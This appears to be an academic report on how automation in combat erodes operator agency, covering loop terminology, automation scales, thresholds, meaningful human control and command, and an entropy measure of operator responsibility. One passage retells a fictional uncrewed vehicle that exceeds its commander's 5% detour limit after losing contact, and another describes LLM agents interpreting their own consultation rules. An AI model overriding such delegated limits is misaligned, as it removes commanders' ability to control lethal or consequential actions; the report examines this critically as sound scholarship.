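# From Human to Automated Combat: Gradual Change or a Tipping Point in Human Agency?

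## Operators, automation and three meanings of a threshold

Automation in combat is the transfer to machines of work that soldiers once did: finding a target, identifying it, choosing to attack it and delivering the weapon. Some of this is old, since landmines explode without anyone's approval and crews have for decades been able to let some missile interceptors fire on their own. More recently, armed forces have adopted software that sifts sensor data and proposes targets to an officer. As machines take on more of the work, people may lose control over the outcome gradually, or they may keep most of it up to some point and lose it there. The subject is sometimes called "comportment", meaning the way people and machines behave together in combat.

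This report concerns the power of the operator, meaning anyone who directs, supervises or approves what a weapon or targeting system does, including an officer who approves targets from a headquarters. The US military's directive on autonomous weapons defines an operator more narrowly, as a person who operates a platform or weapon system (quoted in Sari, 2026). That definition may exclude an officer who only approves a list of targets.

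### One attack, four ways

Suppose a brigade wants to destroy an armoured vehicle moving along a valley road. People or machines have to detect the vehicle, identify it as the enemy's, select it for attack and strike it.

In the oldest version, a crew spots the vehicle through a sight, recognises the type, decides to attack and fires an unguided rocket. In a version with machine advice, software known as a decision-support system scans drone video, marks and labels the vehicle, and puts it forward for attack as a nominated target. An officer must approve the target before a gunner fires. In a third version, the officer has only a veto. The software passes the vehicle straight to an armed drone, which strikes unless the officer intervenes before a countdown on their screen ends. In the last version, the officer chooses a stretch of road and a two-hour period, loads a description of the vehicle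 type and launches a drone that has no link back. The drone searches, finds a match and strikes, and nobody learns which vehicle it hit until afterwards.

These arrangements are usually named for the person's place in a loop with the machine. Scharre (2015), a former US Army Ranger turned defence analyst, defines the terms in his guide *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*. With a person in the loop, the machine performs its function for a while, then stops and waits for human input. With a person on the loop, it continues while the person watches and can step in. With the person out of the loop, it continues and nobody can step in. Scharre used the same terms with diplomats two months later, in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). In the example, the officer who approves is in the loop, the officer with the veto is on it, and the officer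 who launched the unlinked drone is out of it.

### Stages, levels and the trouble with a single ladder

The four versions may look like successive levels of automation. The best-known scale of this kind comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, with their sensors and mechanical arms, for jobs such as search and the recovery of objects. Engineers still cite its ten levels of automation. At the low levels, the computer offers a person a set of options. At higher levels, it picks an option and carries it out unless the person vetoes it, and at the top level it acts without involving the person.

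Those levels mostly describe decision-making. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted a firmer basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, since automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Their model divides a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. For the vehicle on the road, the stages correspond roughly to detecting, identifying, selecting and striking.

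A system's degree of automation then depends on how many stages the machine performs and how completely. Score each stage 0 if a person does it alone, 1 if the machine proposes and a person approves, 2 if the machine proceeds unless a person stops it, and 3 if the machine does it alone. The four attacks, with a fifth added for comparison, look like this:

| Version of the attack | Acquire | Analyse | Select | Carry out | Place of the operator |
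|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Does everything |
| Machine advice | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | In the loop |
| Human veto | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | On the loop |
| No human after activation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Out of the loop |
| Scout with a missile that steers itself unless the gunner takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | In the loop |

One system is clearly more automated than another if it scores at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. Each of the first four rows passes that test against the row above, which is why they look like a ladder. The scout's missile, however, scores lower than the machine-advice version at three stages and higher at the last. Their totals, 2 for the missile and 7 for the machine-advice version, don't settle which is more automated, because the scores record only the order of the levels. Rescoring the last stage as 0, 1, 10 and 11 preserves that order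 but raises the missile's total to 10, while the other stays at 7. Researchers often count automation of a later stage as more than the same level at an earlier one. That convention decides some further cases, but not this one, because here the later stage has the lower level. Researchers would need to know how much, say, automated identification counts relative to automated steering, and no one has established that.

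Real weapons also cannot always be ranked by autonomy, because they automate different functions. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) divides these functions into trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers itself, and sometimes navigates, but a person does the targeting. In the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun, motion detectors handle the targeting, while people control the other functions.

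Which stage of a task is automated can matter more than how much of the task is automated. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) observe that a machine that tracks a target a person has already identified raises far fewer worries than a machine that finds a target and hands the tracking to a person. Anyone who claims that operators lose control at a certain point on a single scale of automation therefore needs to specify which stage became more automated and what happened at the others.

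Scharre goes further in his objection to the ladder, arguing that people use the word "autonomy" for three different things: the task the machine performs, the relationship between machine and person, and the sophistication of the machine. A mine and a toaster both run on simple mechanical switches and leave the person out of the loop once activated, but they perform different tasks and so differ in danger. A sophisticated image classifier may only advise. Scharre concludes that "full autonomy" is meaningless, and he notes that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had by then abandoned levels of autonomy.

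He calls the three dimensions independent. They are conceptually independent, so a more sophisticated machine need not leave less to its operator. In practice, though, sophistication and delegation may rise together, because commanders are unlikely to hand over identification until a machine can do it reasonably well.

### Four components of operator agency

Operator agency is the operator's power to understand, choose and change what happens. The loop terms describe only what the system permits. In a statement quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, a US delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons said that an operator who is only "reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little, if any, judgement. That operator is still in the loop, so explaining what is missing requires breaking agency into its components.

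Causal contribution is the share of the outcome that depends on the operator rather than the machine. Suppose the software nominates a hundred vehicles as targets, and the officer approves them all and would have approved any others. Without the officer's review, the same hundred vehicles would be destroyed, so the officer contributes almost nothing at the moment of approval.

An officer who tossed a coin over each nomination would spare about fifty vehicles, which is a large contribution, but would exercise no judgement. Informed judgement is therefore a separate component. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, say it requires conscious decisions made with enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the attack is lawful. They count it as part of meaningful human control, the disputed standard that people must keep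 enough understanding of, and influence over, a use of force to answer for it.

The ability to intervene in time depends on a working link, a control that stops the weapon, and enough time to use it. If the drone strikes eight seconds after selecting the vehicle and the officer needs twenty to examine the image, the officer can stop the attack but does not have time to judge whether to. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) reports that at least 30 countries had defensive systems with a human-supervised mode, for attacks that come too quickly for a person to approve each shot.

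Sense of agency, the operator's feeling of having caused an outcome, may not match any of this. The officer who approved a hundred vehicles out of habit might feel responsible for every one. The officer who launched the unlinked drone might feel that the machine caused the outcome, even though the choice of road and hour determined which vehicles it could destroy.

That last officer also shows why the loop terms are a poor guide to agency as a whole. An officer who has watched the road for a week and knows that no civilian traffic uses it at night may make a more informed judgement about the launch than a colleague at headquarters makes about nominated targets that arrive once a minute. But the officer cannot respond to anything that happens after launch, such as an ambulance turning onto the road. The officer exercises agency earlier, so a measurement taken only at the moment of the strike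 would miss it.

### A sharp drop, a cut-off and a tipping point

People who say automation has crossed a threshold can mean three different things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

People who describe a threshold may mean that a component of agency drops sharply. For instance, cutting the time an officer has for each target from sixty seconds to fifteen might reduce informed judgement only slightly, while cutting it from fifteen to ten might reduce it a great deal. There would then be a sharp drop near fifteen seconds. An experiment could refute this kind of claim. The claim also needs a scale with units, because dropping "faster than before" means losing more per second, or per extra target, and the stages and levels have no such unit. With a scale that only ranks systems, researchers can report that one step reduced agency more than the next, but not that the steps were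 the same size.

A cut-off is a line that a rule or a moral standard sets, whether or not anything changes abruptly there. Legal alcohol limits for drivers are an example. Driving skill doesn't collapse at the limit, but legislators need a line, and they put it where the risk seems too high. An army could also forbid its officers to approve a target in under thirty seconds. Evidence that performance declines smoothly through the thirtieth second would not refute the rule. A critic would have to argue that thirty seconds is the wrong place for the line, or that time is the wrong thing to regulate.

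A tipping point, in the strict sense, is a point beyond which change feeds on itself and is hard to reverse. Suppose officers approve nominated targets all day and no longer practise recognising vehicles. As their skill fades, they rely more on the software and practise even less. If the brigade later switches the software off, their skill does not return to its earlier level. This loss might happen gradually over years and still involve a tipping point. If a commander instead cuts review time to five seconds, the officers' judgement might collapse but recover the day the commander restores the time. That would be a sharp drop without a tipping point. To distinguish the two cases, an observer has to follow the same unit over time and see what happens when someone tries to reverse the change.

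### Why definitions of an autonomous weapon still differ

A definition of an autonomous weapon sets a cut-off, and in 2026 scholars and governments still set it in different places. Lundgren and Wood sort the definitions into two families. The "standard" view covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further human input after activation. The US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share its essentials. Lundgren and Wood find this view too broad for most purposes because it covers landmines and decades-old missile interceptors. Read literally, it might even cover a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda.

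"Demanding" definitions add conditions. The British defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons; it has since softened the wording. The philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard require, among many other things, that a machine can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood reply that no army could lawfully test and field a weapon that rewrites its own rules, so anyone who accepts the definition has already accepted a ban. This objection seems too strong, since Taddeo and Blanchard treat rule-changing as optional. But Lundgren and Wood are right that a definition can settle the argument in advance. They propose a minimal definition with slots for the level of autonomy, the functions it covers, the type of target and so on.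 However, it has only one slot for the level, and a weapon that is highly automated at one stage and barely automated at another would need a slot for each stage.

Diplomats have had the same trouble. A Group of Governmental Experts has worked on a text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts or bans weapons its members consider indiscriminate or excessively injurious. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if a person sets the target's parameters beforehand, so the unlinked drone above would count. The draft also left open the possibility of excluding certain types of system later.

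At a session in September 2025, delegations disputed whether the word "identify" belonged in the text (Varella, *Make It or Break It*, 2025). If identifying is a separate condition, a weapon that only chooses among vehicles a person has already identified falls outside the definition. The Red Cross has treated identifying as part of selecting, in which case the extra word does not change the definition.

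A year later the argument was about design and capability. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the group's chair says that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group considered but did not adopt proposals based on its design purpose or primary function. Lundgren and Wood object that the agreed wording, which refers to engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life, can then cover weapons built only to destroy objects, because falling debris also kills people. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have selected themselves and a class of targets within which the system determines what to strike. A drone sent against "any armoured vehicle in this valley" falls into the second category and remains within the definition.

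The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. But Austria complained that paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots also told reporters that states had diluted the text in the final hours, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The chair called the result a "working characterization". In November, the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

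## Arguments over whether a continuous scale can have a threshold

States can agree to put a cut-off anywhere on a scale of automation, but operators may not lose anything in particular at that point. Philosophers and military writers have mostly argued about whether they do, rather than measured it. Several describe a smooth scale and then say that people lose control somewhere along it, without saying where.

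### What fixes the point

In *From Smart to Autonomous Weapons*, Steele and Heinze place weapons on a "sliding scale" of autonomy. Remotely piloted aircraft are at one end, with pilots who decide when and where to fire even if the aircraft takes off, lands and locates targets by itself. Naval systems such as Aegis are further along. They identify a target, but the crew decides whether to fire. Weapons that identify and destroy targets with no human input are at the far end.

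They worry about the middle of the scale as well as the end. They argue that a crew that trusts the computer's identification is still responsible for firing, but that the computer acts as a "moral buffer" that lets the crew feel the machine decided. Their example is Iran Air 655, the airliner an American warship shot down in 1988. Further along the scale, a weapon can depart further from what its programmers and commanders intended. "At some point", these people can no longer control or predict it, and it becomes difficult to hold them responsible.

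The threshold would fall in a different place depending on whether it is defined by loss of control or loss of predictability. Nobody can control an unguided rocket after launch, but the crew can predict roughly where it will land. An officer with a veto over an armed drone may be able to stop it at any moment without being able to predict which vehicle it will choose next. Loss of control can be abrupt, because a radio link either works or fails. But it doesn't follow the scale of autonomy, since the rocket can't be controlled even though it has no autonomy.

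An attack can be more or less predictable, depending on how much detail someone wants. An officer who launches a drone with no link back can predict that it will strike an armoured vehicle on a certain stretch of road within two hours, but not which vehicle, or when. *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus, 2022) makes the same observation about a weapon programmed to hunt tanks. If the officer extends the two hours to two days and the stretch of road to the whole valley, the prediction becomes less informative with every added hour and kilometre, but nothing on the scale itself marks where the prediction becomes too vague.

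Unpredictability also excuses people less readily than Steele and Heinze suggest. Leveringhaus points out that commanders who deploy a weapon knowing it may behave in unforeseen ways have chosen to impose that risk on everyone nearby. A driver who shuts their eyes on a motorway cannot predict whom they will hit, and we blame them more for that.

Leveringhaus also offers a more definite candidate for the threshold, the point at which people lose the chance to revise a decision to kill. On this view, human agency in war includes the power to refuse. Soldiers have often held their fire even when ordered to shoot, and pity or mercy can be a good reason to spare someone whom the law allows them to kill. A weapon that cannot be recalled will attack once it has selected a target.

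Almost every weapon crosses that line, including a rocket, which its crew can't take back in flight. Weapons differ in how long before the strike the last chance comes, and in how much can change in the meantime. For the rocket it may be a few seconds, and for the unlinked drone it may be two hours, in which an ambulance could arrive or a crew could abandon its vehicle and surrender. So although the line looks sharp, because somebody either has such a chance or doesn't, weapons that cross it still differ along a continuous scale.

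The chance may also exist only in name. Leveringhaus recalls that NATO pilots over Kosovo released their bombs from 15,000 feet at targets they never saw, and concedes that an operator's power to override an automatic system may be "vanishingly small". Leveringhaus replies that the pilots still had to press the button, and that where the power to override is negligible, many weapons already in service are more troubling than people assume. This is consistent, but it makes the moral loss depend on how large the chance is, not only on whether it exists. Leveringhaus also allows that saving enough lives could justify the loss.

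### One second at a time

If all these quantities change gradually, it may seem that no threshold can exist. This reasoning resembles the puzzle of the heap, which ancient writers credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. If taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then after enough removals a single grain must also be a heap.

The same reasoning works with the time an officer has to review each nominated target:

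1. Sixty seconds are enough for informed judgement.
2. If some number of seconds is enough, one second less is also enough.
3. Therefore, after sixty such steps, no time at all is enough.

The conclusion is absurd, and the argument also works in reverse. Zero seconds is clearly not enough, and if one more second never makes the difference, sixty seconds isn't enough either. The two versions contradict each other, and both rely on the idea that a single second never matters, so that idea cannot be entirely true.

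An invented example shows how it fails. Suppose an officer who has *t* seconds to review a target has a probability of 1 − e^(−*t*/10) of noticing that the software has labelled a civilian lorry as an armoured vehicle. No experiment supports this exact curve, but it has the right general form, because an officer would catch nearly every such error in a long review and few in a very short one.

| Review time | Chance of noticing the error | Loss from cutting one more second |
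|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 99.8% | 0.03 percentage points |
| 30 seconds | 95.0% | 0.5 points |
| 20 seconds | 86.5% | 1.4 points |
| 10 seconds | 63.2% | 3.9 points |
| 5 seconds | 39.3% | 6.4 points |
| 1 second | 9.5% | 9.5 points |

Each lost second makes the officer miss more errors, and each increase is about a tenth larger than the one before. The officer goes from catching almost every error to catching none, without a sharp drop at any point. The second premise sounds right because the first few cuts have a negligible effect, but the losses add up.

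Philosophers disagree about where the argument fails. Some treat truth as a matter of degree. If "this is enough time" goes from fully true at sixty seconds to fully false at zero in equal steps, then each claim that one second makes no difference is only 59/60 true, and the sixty small shortfalls add up to a conclusion that is completely false. Others, notably Timothy Williamson, hold that a precise boundary exists but that we cannot know where it is. On both views, the two ends of the scale differ even though no boundary between them is visible.

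The puzzle doesn't rule out a sharp drop in measured performance either, because it concerns the meaning of the word "enough". If an officer's screen takes eight seconds to load an image, cutting the review from nine seconds to seven removes any chance of seeing the target. Only measuring the actual system could reveal such a drop.

A cut-off can be reasonable even on the smooth curve, since its exact value is arbitrary only within a range that can be justified. Suppose a brigade decides that its officers must catch at least nine errors in ten. The formula gives a little over 23 seconds, which the brigade might round up to 25. A cut-off of 24 seconds would have worked as well, but five seconds would not, because officers would then miss six errors in ten.

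A written minimum is also useful, even though nothing special happens at the number chosen. Without one, a commander under pressure can always defend cutting another second, and a series of such cuts would eventually leave the officers no time.

### Agents built on language models

The heap argument assumes that each step differs from the last only in degree. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that the recent step to agents built on large language models is different. In these agents, a model plans how to reach a goal, uses tools such as databases or sensors, checks the results and repeats the process until it has finished. Davidovic holds that when some of these agents are used to prepare lethal attacks, people cannot exercise effective judgement, even if a person still approves every strike.

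The main example is data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors and sources into one picture. Older software needs inputs in a standard format, and somebody has to decide in advance what should trigger an alert, such as an object crossing a perimeter. An agent could take an instruction in ordinary language halfway through an operation. A commander might ask which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent could search all available feeds, find that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and return a probable answer with its reasoning.

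Davidovic identifies four features that make such agents useful and also displace human judgement:

- **Initiative.** The agent can send another drone or switch to a different sensor without going back to the operator. It also determines when to consult a person. Even if programmers have written a rule for this, the language model interprets the rule.
- **Interpretation.** The agent works out what conflicting and unstructured reports mean. If radar gives a vehicle's speed as 45 miles an hour and a camera gives 38, it may conclude that both have found the same vehicle. The operator may be unable to reconstruct why.
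- **Goal-directedness.** Told to maintain air superiority over a sector, the agent breaks the order into smaller goals and reorders them when a new radar track appears. In doing so, it reformulates what the commander intended.
- **Dynamic memory.** The agent might have rated an area as low-threat six hours ago, then raise the rating because a similar pattern once preceded an ambush. An observer may not be able to tell whether it knew something they didn't or made a mistake.

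To connect these features to a loss of agency, Davidovic proposes a bare minimum for human agency. Human judgement must be a key part of what explains and justifies the outcome, meaning something we would ordinarily mention first if asked why it happened. A person's click isn't enough, even if the attack would not have happened without it. Data fusion largely explains why a force hit one target rather than another. If an AI agent supplies the initiative and interpretation in data fusion, human judgement no longer provides that part of the explanation.

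One objection is that people exercised judgement earlier, when they designed and tested the agent. Davidovic accepts that a person need not act at every step, but replies that if an agent keeps revising its goals and memory, the result is too far removed from those people's intentions. Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic thinks the agent would make so many decisions, so quickly, that a second AI system would have to supervise it. The human supervisor would then be judging whether the software was performing normally rather than whether a truck was a lawful target.

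The most obvious objection is that a military officer still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this officer to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere, and the prosecutor charges an innocent person. We would explain the error by what the police officer left out, not by the prosecutor's signature on the papers.

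The comparison works because the missing video was decisive, but it is less convincing where the person giving final approval has other evidence. Suppose an agent nominates a hundred vehicles and the officer, who can open the original drone footage, rejects thirty because they are carrying farm produce. The officer's judgement explains why those thirty survived and, if the officer examined the rest with equal care, helps explain why the other seventy did not. Whether approving an agent's list is an empty formality therefore depends on what the officer can see and has time to check.

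The claim of a difference in kind is also weaker than it first appears, because designers can give an agent more or less initiative, and Davidovic recommends building some control rules that a language model does not interpret. In the reply about designers and testers, Davidovic says that "at some point" human judgement is too far removed from the outcome, and ends the paper by urging limits on that distance. Davidovic explains well what increases the distance, and why a change in who interprets the evidence may matter more than a small gain in speed, but leaves open where the distance becomes too great. Steele and Heinze faced much the same difficulty.

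The argument partly concerns systems that armies may not have yet. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, the American company Anduril's battle-management platform, has a language model at its core. But the US defence department's strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in battle management and decision support, and a few days later the department's innovation unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct uncrewed vehicles in plain language. Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and mainly wants governments to stop treating a human signature as the principal safeguard.

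### Shared agency and machines that direct people

Some writers reject the idea that a person hands agency over to a machine piece by piece. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes agency as distributed, meaning it arises from how people and machines work together and cannot be found by examining either alone. An officer's decision about a vehicle depends on which images the software displays, which depends on what engineers taught the software to recognise and the data they used. The officer's choices may in turn affect what the software shows next.

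On this account, working practices lie along a spectrum, with more room for human agency at one end and for machine agency at the other. The same software could sit at different points on the spectrum in two headquarters if one gave its officers time to question each recommendation and the other expected them to keep up with a quota. Bode warns that a person in the loop can be there only for show, and lists several factors that push practice towards the machine end, including too much data, too little time, the military ambition to fight at machine speed and people's tendency to trust automated advice over their own reasoning.

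The idea of a spectrum is useful in practice because it directs attention to what units actually do. But a single spectrum implies that the person loses whatever the machine gains, which need not be true. Software that searches a month of drone video might show an officer that a school bus uses the valley road every morning. The software then has more influence on the decision, but the officer also has better grounds for making it. Bode recognises that such systems give people abilities they would otherwise lack while removing context they need. A single position on a line can't represent both effects, which is one reason to keep the components of operator agency separate.

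Bode says that if the balance shifts far enough, moral agency will be "reduced or perhaps even lost". As a remedy, Bode proposes that armies map their practices, track how they change and set thresholds of risk, and acknowledges that this involves ethical choices. The thresholds would therefore be chosen cut-offs, and nobody would need to show that agency collapses at any of them.

Bode and Davidovic disagree about where to put the thresholds. Bode suggests that leaving more to the machine may be less of a problem in data processing than in nominating targets. Davidovic argues that the damage occurs in data processing, because it determines which targets anyone considers. The disagreement matters to an army deciding what to restrict. It could be partly settled by checking how often an error in processing survives into the final list, and whether the officers who review the list can detect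 it.

A reversal of roles might be a clearer threshold. Scharre has called teams of people and machines "centaurs", after the creature with a human head and a horse's body, because the human directs and the machine carries out the instructions. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect many teams to resemble the minotaur, which had a bull's head on a human body, with machines directing people. AI has advanced faster at planning and recognising targets than robots have at climbing through rubble or loading guns. In land and naval warfare, it may therefore be easier to replace the people who make decisions than those who do the physical work. Their civilian example is the Amazon warehouse, where software tells workers what to collect and where to find it.

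This reversal could happen without a high degree of automation. A gun crew that tows, loads and fires by hand still does a great deal of the work, but if software chooses the targets, the crew no longer has any part in that choice.

Sparrow and Henschke describe how advice could turn into command. In their example, a soldier's headset marks a figure as a threat. Since the system has usually been right, the soldier is inclined to believe it. It also draws on sensors the soldier can't see, so ignoring it may be unwise. Once it performs well enough, a soldier who overrules it puts the rest of the squad at risk. Eventually, its advice has the psychological force of an order, and perhaps the institutional force as well. Experiments on people acting under orders are relevant to the psychological part of this claim.

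Most of that process would be gradual, but the institutional part could happen suddenly. An army could introduce a rule on a particular day requiring soldiers to justify in writing any decision to reject a recommendation. Soldiers may well care whether people or machines are in charge. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where people directed the machines than in one where machines directed the people.

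Sparrow and Henschke suspect that some weapons with a person in the loop are already minotaurs, because their operators are unlikely to contradict the machine. They name the Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, and a related land system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. Their reason isn't enough on its own, because an operator who always agrees may have stopped thinking, or may be watching a system that has always been right and be ready to stop it when it isn't. Telling these apart would require seeing what the operator does when the machine is wrong.

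They also admit that the contrast is overdrawn and depends on how one draws the team's boundary. If an AI squad leader takes orders from a human captain, the squad is a minotaur and the company is a centaur. If both descriptions are correct, an army could lose human direction at one level and keep it at another, so anyone who reports a threshold needs to specify the level.

### Control, command and orders given in advance

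The arguments so far assume that an operator should have control over each attack, or something close to it. This standard is usually called meaningful human control, but its best-known philosophical account does not require a person to approve every strike. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, adapts a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza held that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own.

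Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the "tracing" condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for its effects.

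Tracking, or how well a system responds to the relevant human reasons, comes in degrees. Suppose an officer sends a drone down a valley road and has reasons to spare ambulances, surrendering crews and farm lorries. A drone that breaks off for an ambulance responds to one of those reasons. A better drone responds to all of them, at night and in dust as well as on a clear day. Performance could decline smoothly as conditions get worse, but some failures matter far more than others, and recognising ten kinds of lorry doesn't make up for ignoring surrender.

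Tracing also faces the heap problem, even though it looks more like a yes-or-no matter because either at least one person meets the condition or nobody does. The condition requires understanding, which comes in degrees, and someone has to decide how much is sufficient. Unlike tracking, though, tracing could fail overnight with no change in the degree of automation. For example, one engineer may know both how the drone's recognition software behaves in dust and how the brigade uses it. If she leaves, the remaining engineers may know the software and the officers may know the road, but there may be nobody who understands how the software will behave on that road.

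Hepworth and colleagues think that control is the wrong standard for armies and propose "meaningful human command" instead. They find four common elements in earlier definitions of control: training and clear information for operators, the means and time to intervene, testing for predictable behaviour, and a framework of accountability. They define meaningful human control as a relationship in which a person directly oversees a system and can intervene. An enemy can jam the link this requires, and waiting for a person sacrifices the speed that made the machine attractive.

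Their model is mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the limits, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Much of their criticism applies only to control understood as continuous supervision. A machine that stays within its commander's intent is responding to the commander's reasons, which is close to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for.

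A fictional story in their chapter shows where command becomes difficult. A medic loads a wounded soldier onto an uncrewed ground vehicle, and the commander orders it to take a partly covered route to a field hospital. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey, the vehicle must notify the commander with a recommendation. It slows down to avoid raising dust, which adds 2 to 3% and is within its authority. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7%, and the vehicle's message fails to get through, but it takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about the detour partway through and approves.

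Hepworth and colleagues treat this as the disciplined initiative a good human subordinate would show. For a casualty on the way to surgery, it is probably the right decision. But because the vehicle couldn't consult anyone, it went beyond the limit at which the commander wanted to be consulted. Suppose an armed drone had orders to check before attacking near houses, and lost its link as an enemy vehicle pulled up beside one. The same reasoning could permit the attack. Mission command between people relies on mutual trust, and Hepworth and colleagues agree that a machine cannot take part in that trust. A commander who delegates to a machine therefore needs some limits that hold when communication fails.

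Such limits are central to an earlier proposal with the same name. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients record the treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. Before an operation, a commander would work through possible situations in simulation. In the simulation, engineers would slow down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds and speed up an undersea patrol that lasts months, so that a person could consider each decision at a human pace. The signed directive would record the authorised missions, the legal limits, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what.

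Devitt holds commanders responsible only if they are free to decide, know the relevant facts, are capable of the task and can foresee the consequences reasonably well. Someone who signs after receiving partial or slanted information does not meet these conditions.

This shifts the operator's agency to an earlier time, and how much remains depends on how well the directive anticipates events. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that medical advance directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and earlier conversations seldom covered what actually happens. The reply is that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, which nobody can do with an illness. That seems reasonable for a torpedo sent to disable one ship, but less so for a drone that spends two days over a town, where the share of situations the commander foresaw would probably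 shrink over time.

Defenders of command also point out that commanders have always acted through people whom they do not control in detail. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep when her ship is involved in a negligent collision. The navy still relieves her of command, because she remains responsible for the tasks she delegates. Filler argues that a commander who authorises an autonomous system exercises judgement earlier, when setting its limits. Filler also compares a commander who accepts an algorithm's output without questioning it to one who orders fire on an unverified report.

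This is a good answer to the claim that nobody would be responsible, but it is less relevant to agency. The sleeping captain answers for the collision even if she could have done nothing about it that night, so an institution can hold someone responsible who had no power over the event. Accountability therefore doesn't guarantee agency. Filler similarly warns that traceability, the technical ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, doesn't guarantee accountability.

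Delegation to people also keeps human judgement further down the chain. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. His snipers reported enemy movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised fire, but his men shot at the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

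Ramos relied on evidence that others had selected, much like Davidovic's prosecutor. But the snipers who supplied it were looking at the ridge themselves, and any of them could have raised doubts. If software had replaced them, Ramos might have received the same report and borne the same responsibility, with fewer people able to question it. He opposes removing people from lethal decisions, but thinks a system that could flag contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome.

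## Measuring how much of the outcome the operator determines

Davidovic and Bode both treat human agency as something an army can have more or less of, but neither gives a unit for measuring it. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a score between 0 and 1 for the operator's unique share in determining what a system does. They call this share "causal responsibility" and distinguish it from the duties an organisation assigns to its operators and from legal or moral blame.

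### Entropy and the operator's share

The score is based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If an event has a 90% chance of happening, it is easier to guess than a coin toss, and its entropy is 0.47 bits. The formula multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by its base-2 logarithm, adds the results and reverses the sign:

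H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Conditional entropy, written H(Z|Y), is the average uncertainty that remains about Z for someone who already knows Y. Let Z be whether the system attacks a particular entity, such as a vehicle on the valley road, and let Y be the machine's classification of that entity. The operator's share is then:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

If an observer who sees only the machine's labels can always predict which vehicles the brigade will attack, no uncertainty remains and the operator's share is 0. If the labels don't help the observer at all, the outcome is independent of the machine and the share is 1. Douer and Meyer attribute any remaining uncertainty to the operator because they assume nothing else in the system adds noise. In the general version of the formula, Y includes everything the machine senses, infers and selects, so the formula can describe machines that automate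 different stages of a task.

To see how the score works, suppose the machine labels half of all entities as targets, and the operator overrides target and non-target labels equally often.

| Override rate | Operator's share, Resp(Z) | Loss if the rate falls by one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The curve has no break, but it gets steeper as the rate of disagreement with the machine approaches zero. It falls about five times as far between 1% and 0% as between 25% and 24%, which might look like a sharp drop among operators who hardly ever disagree.

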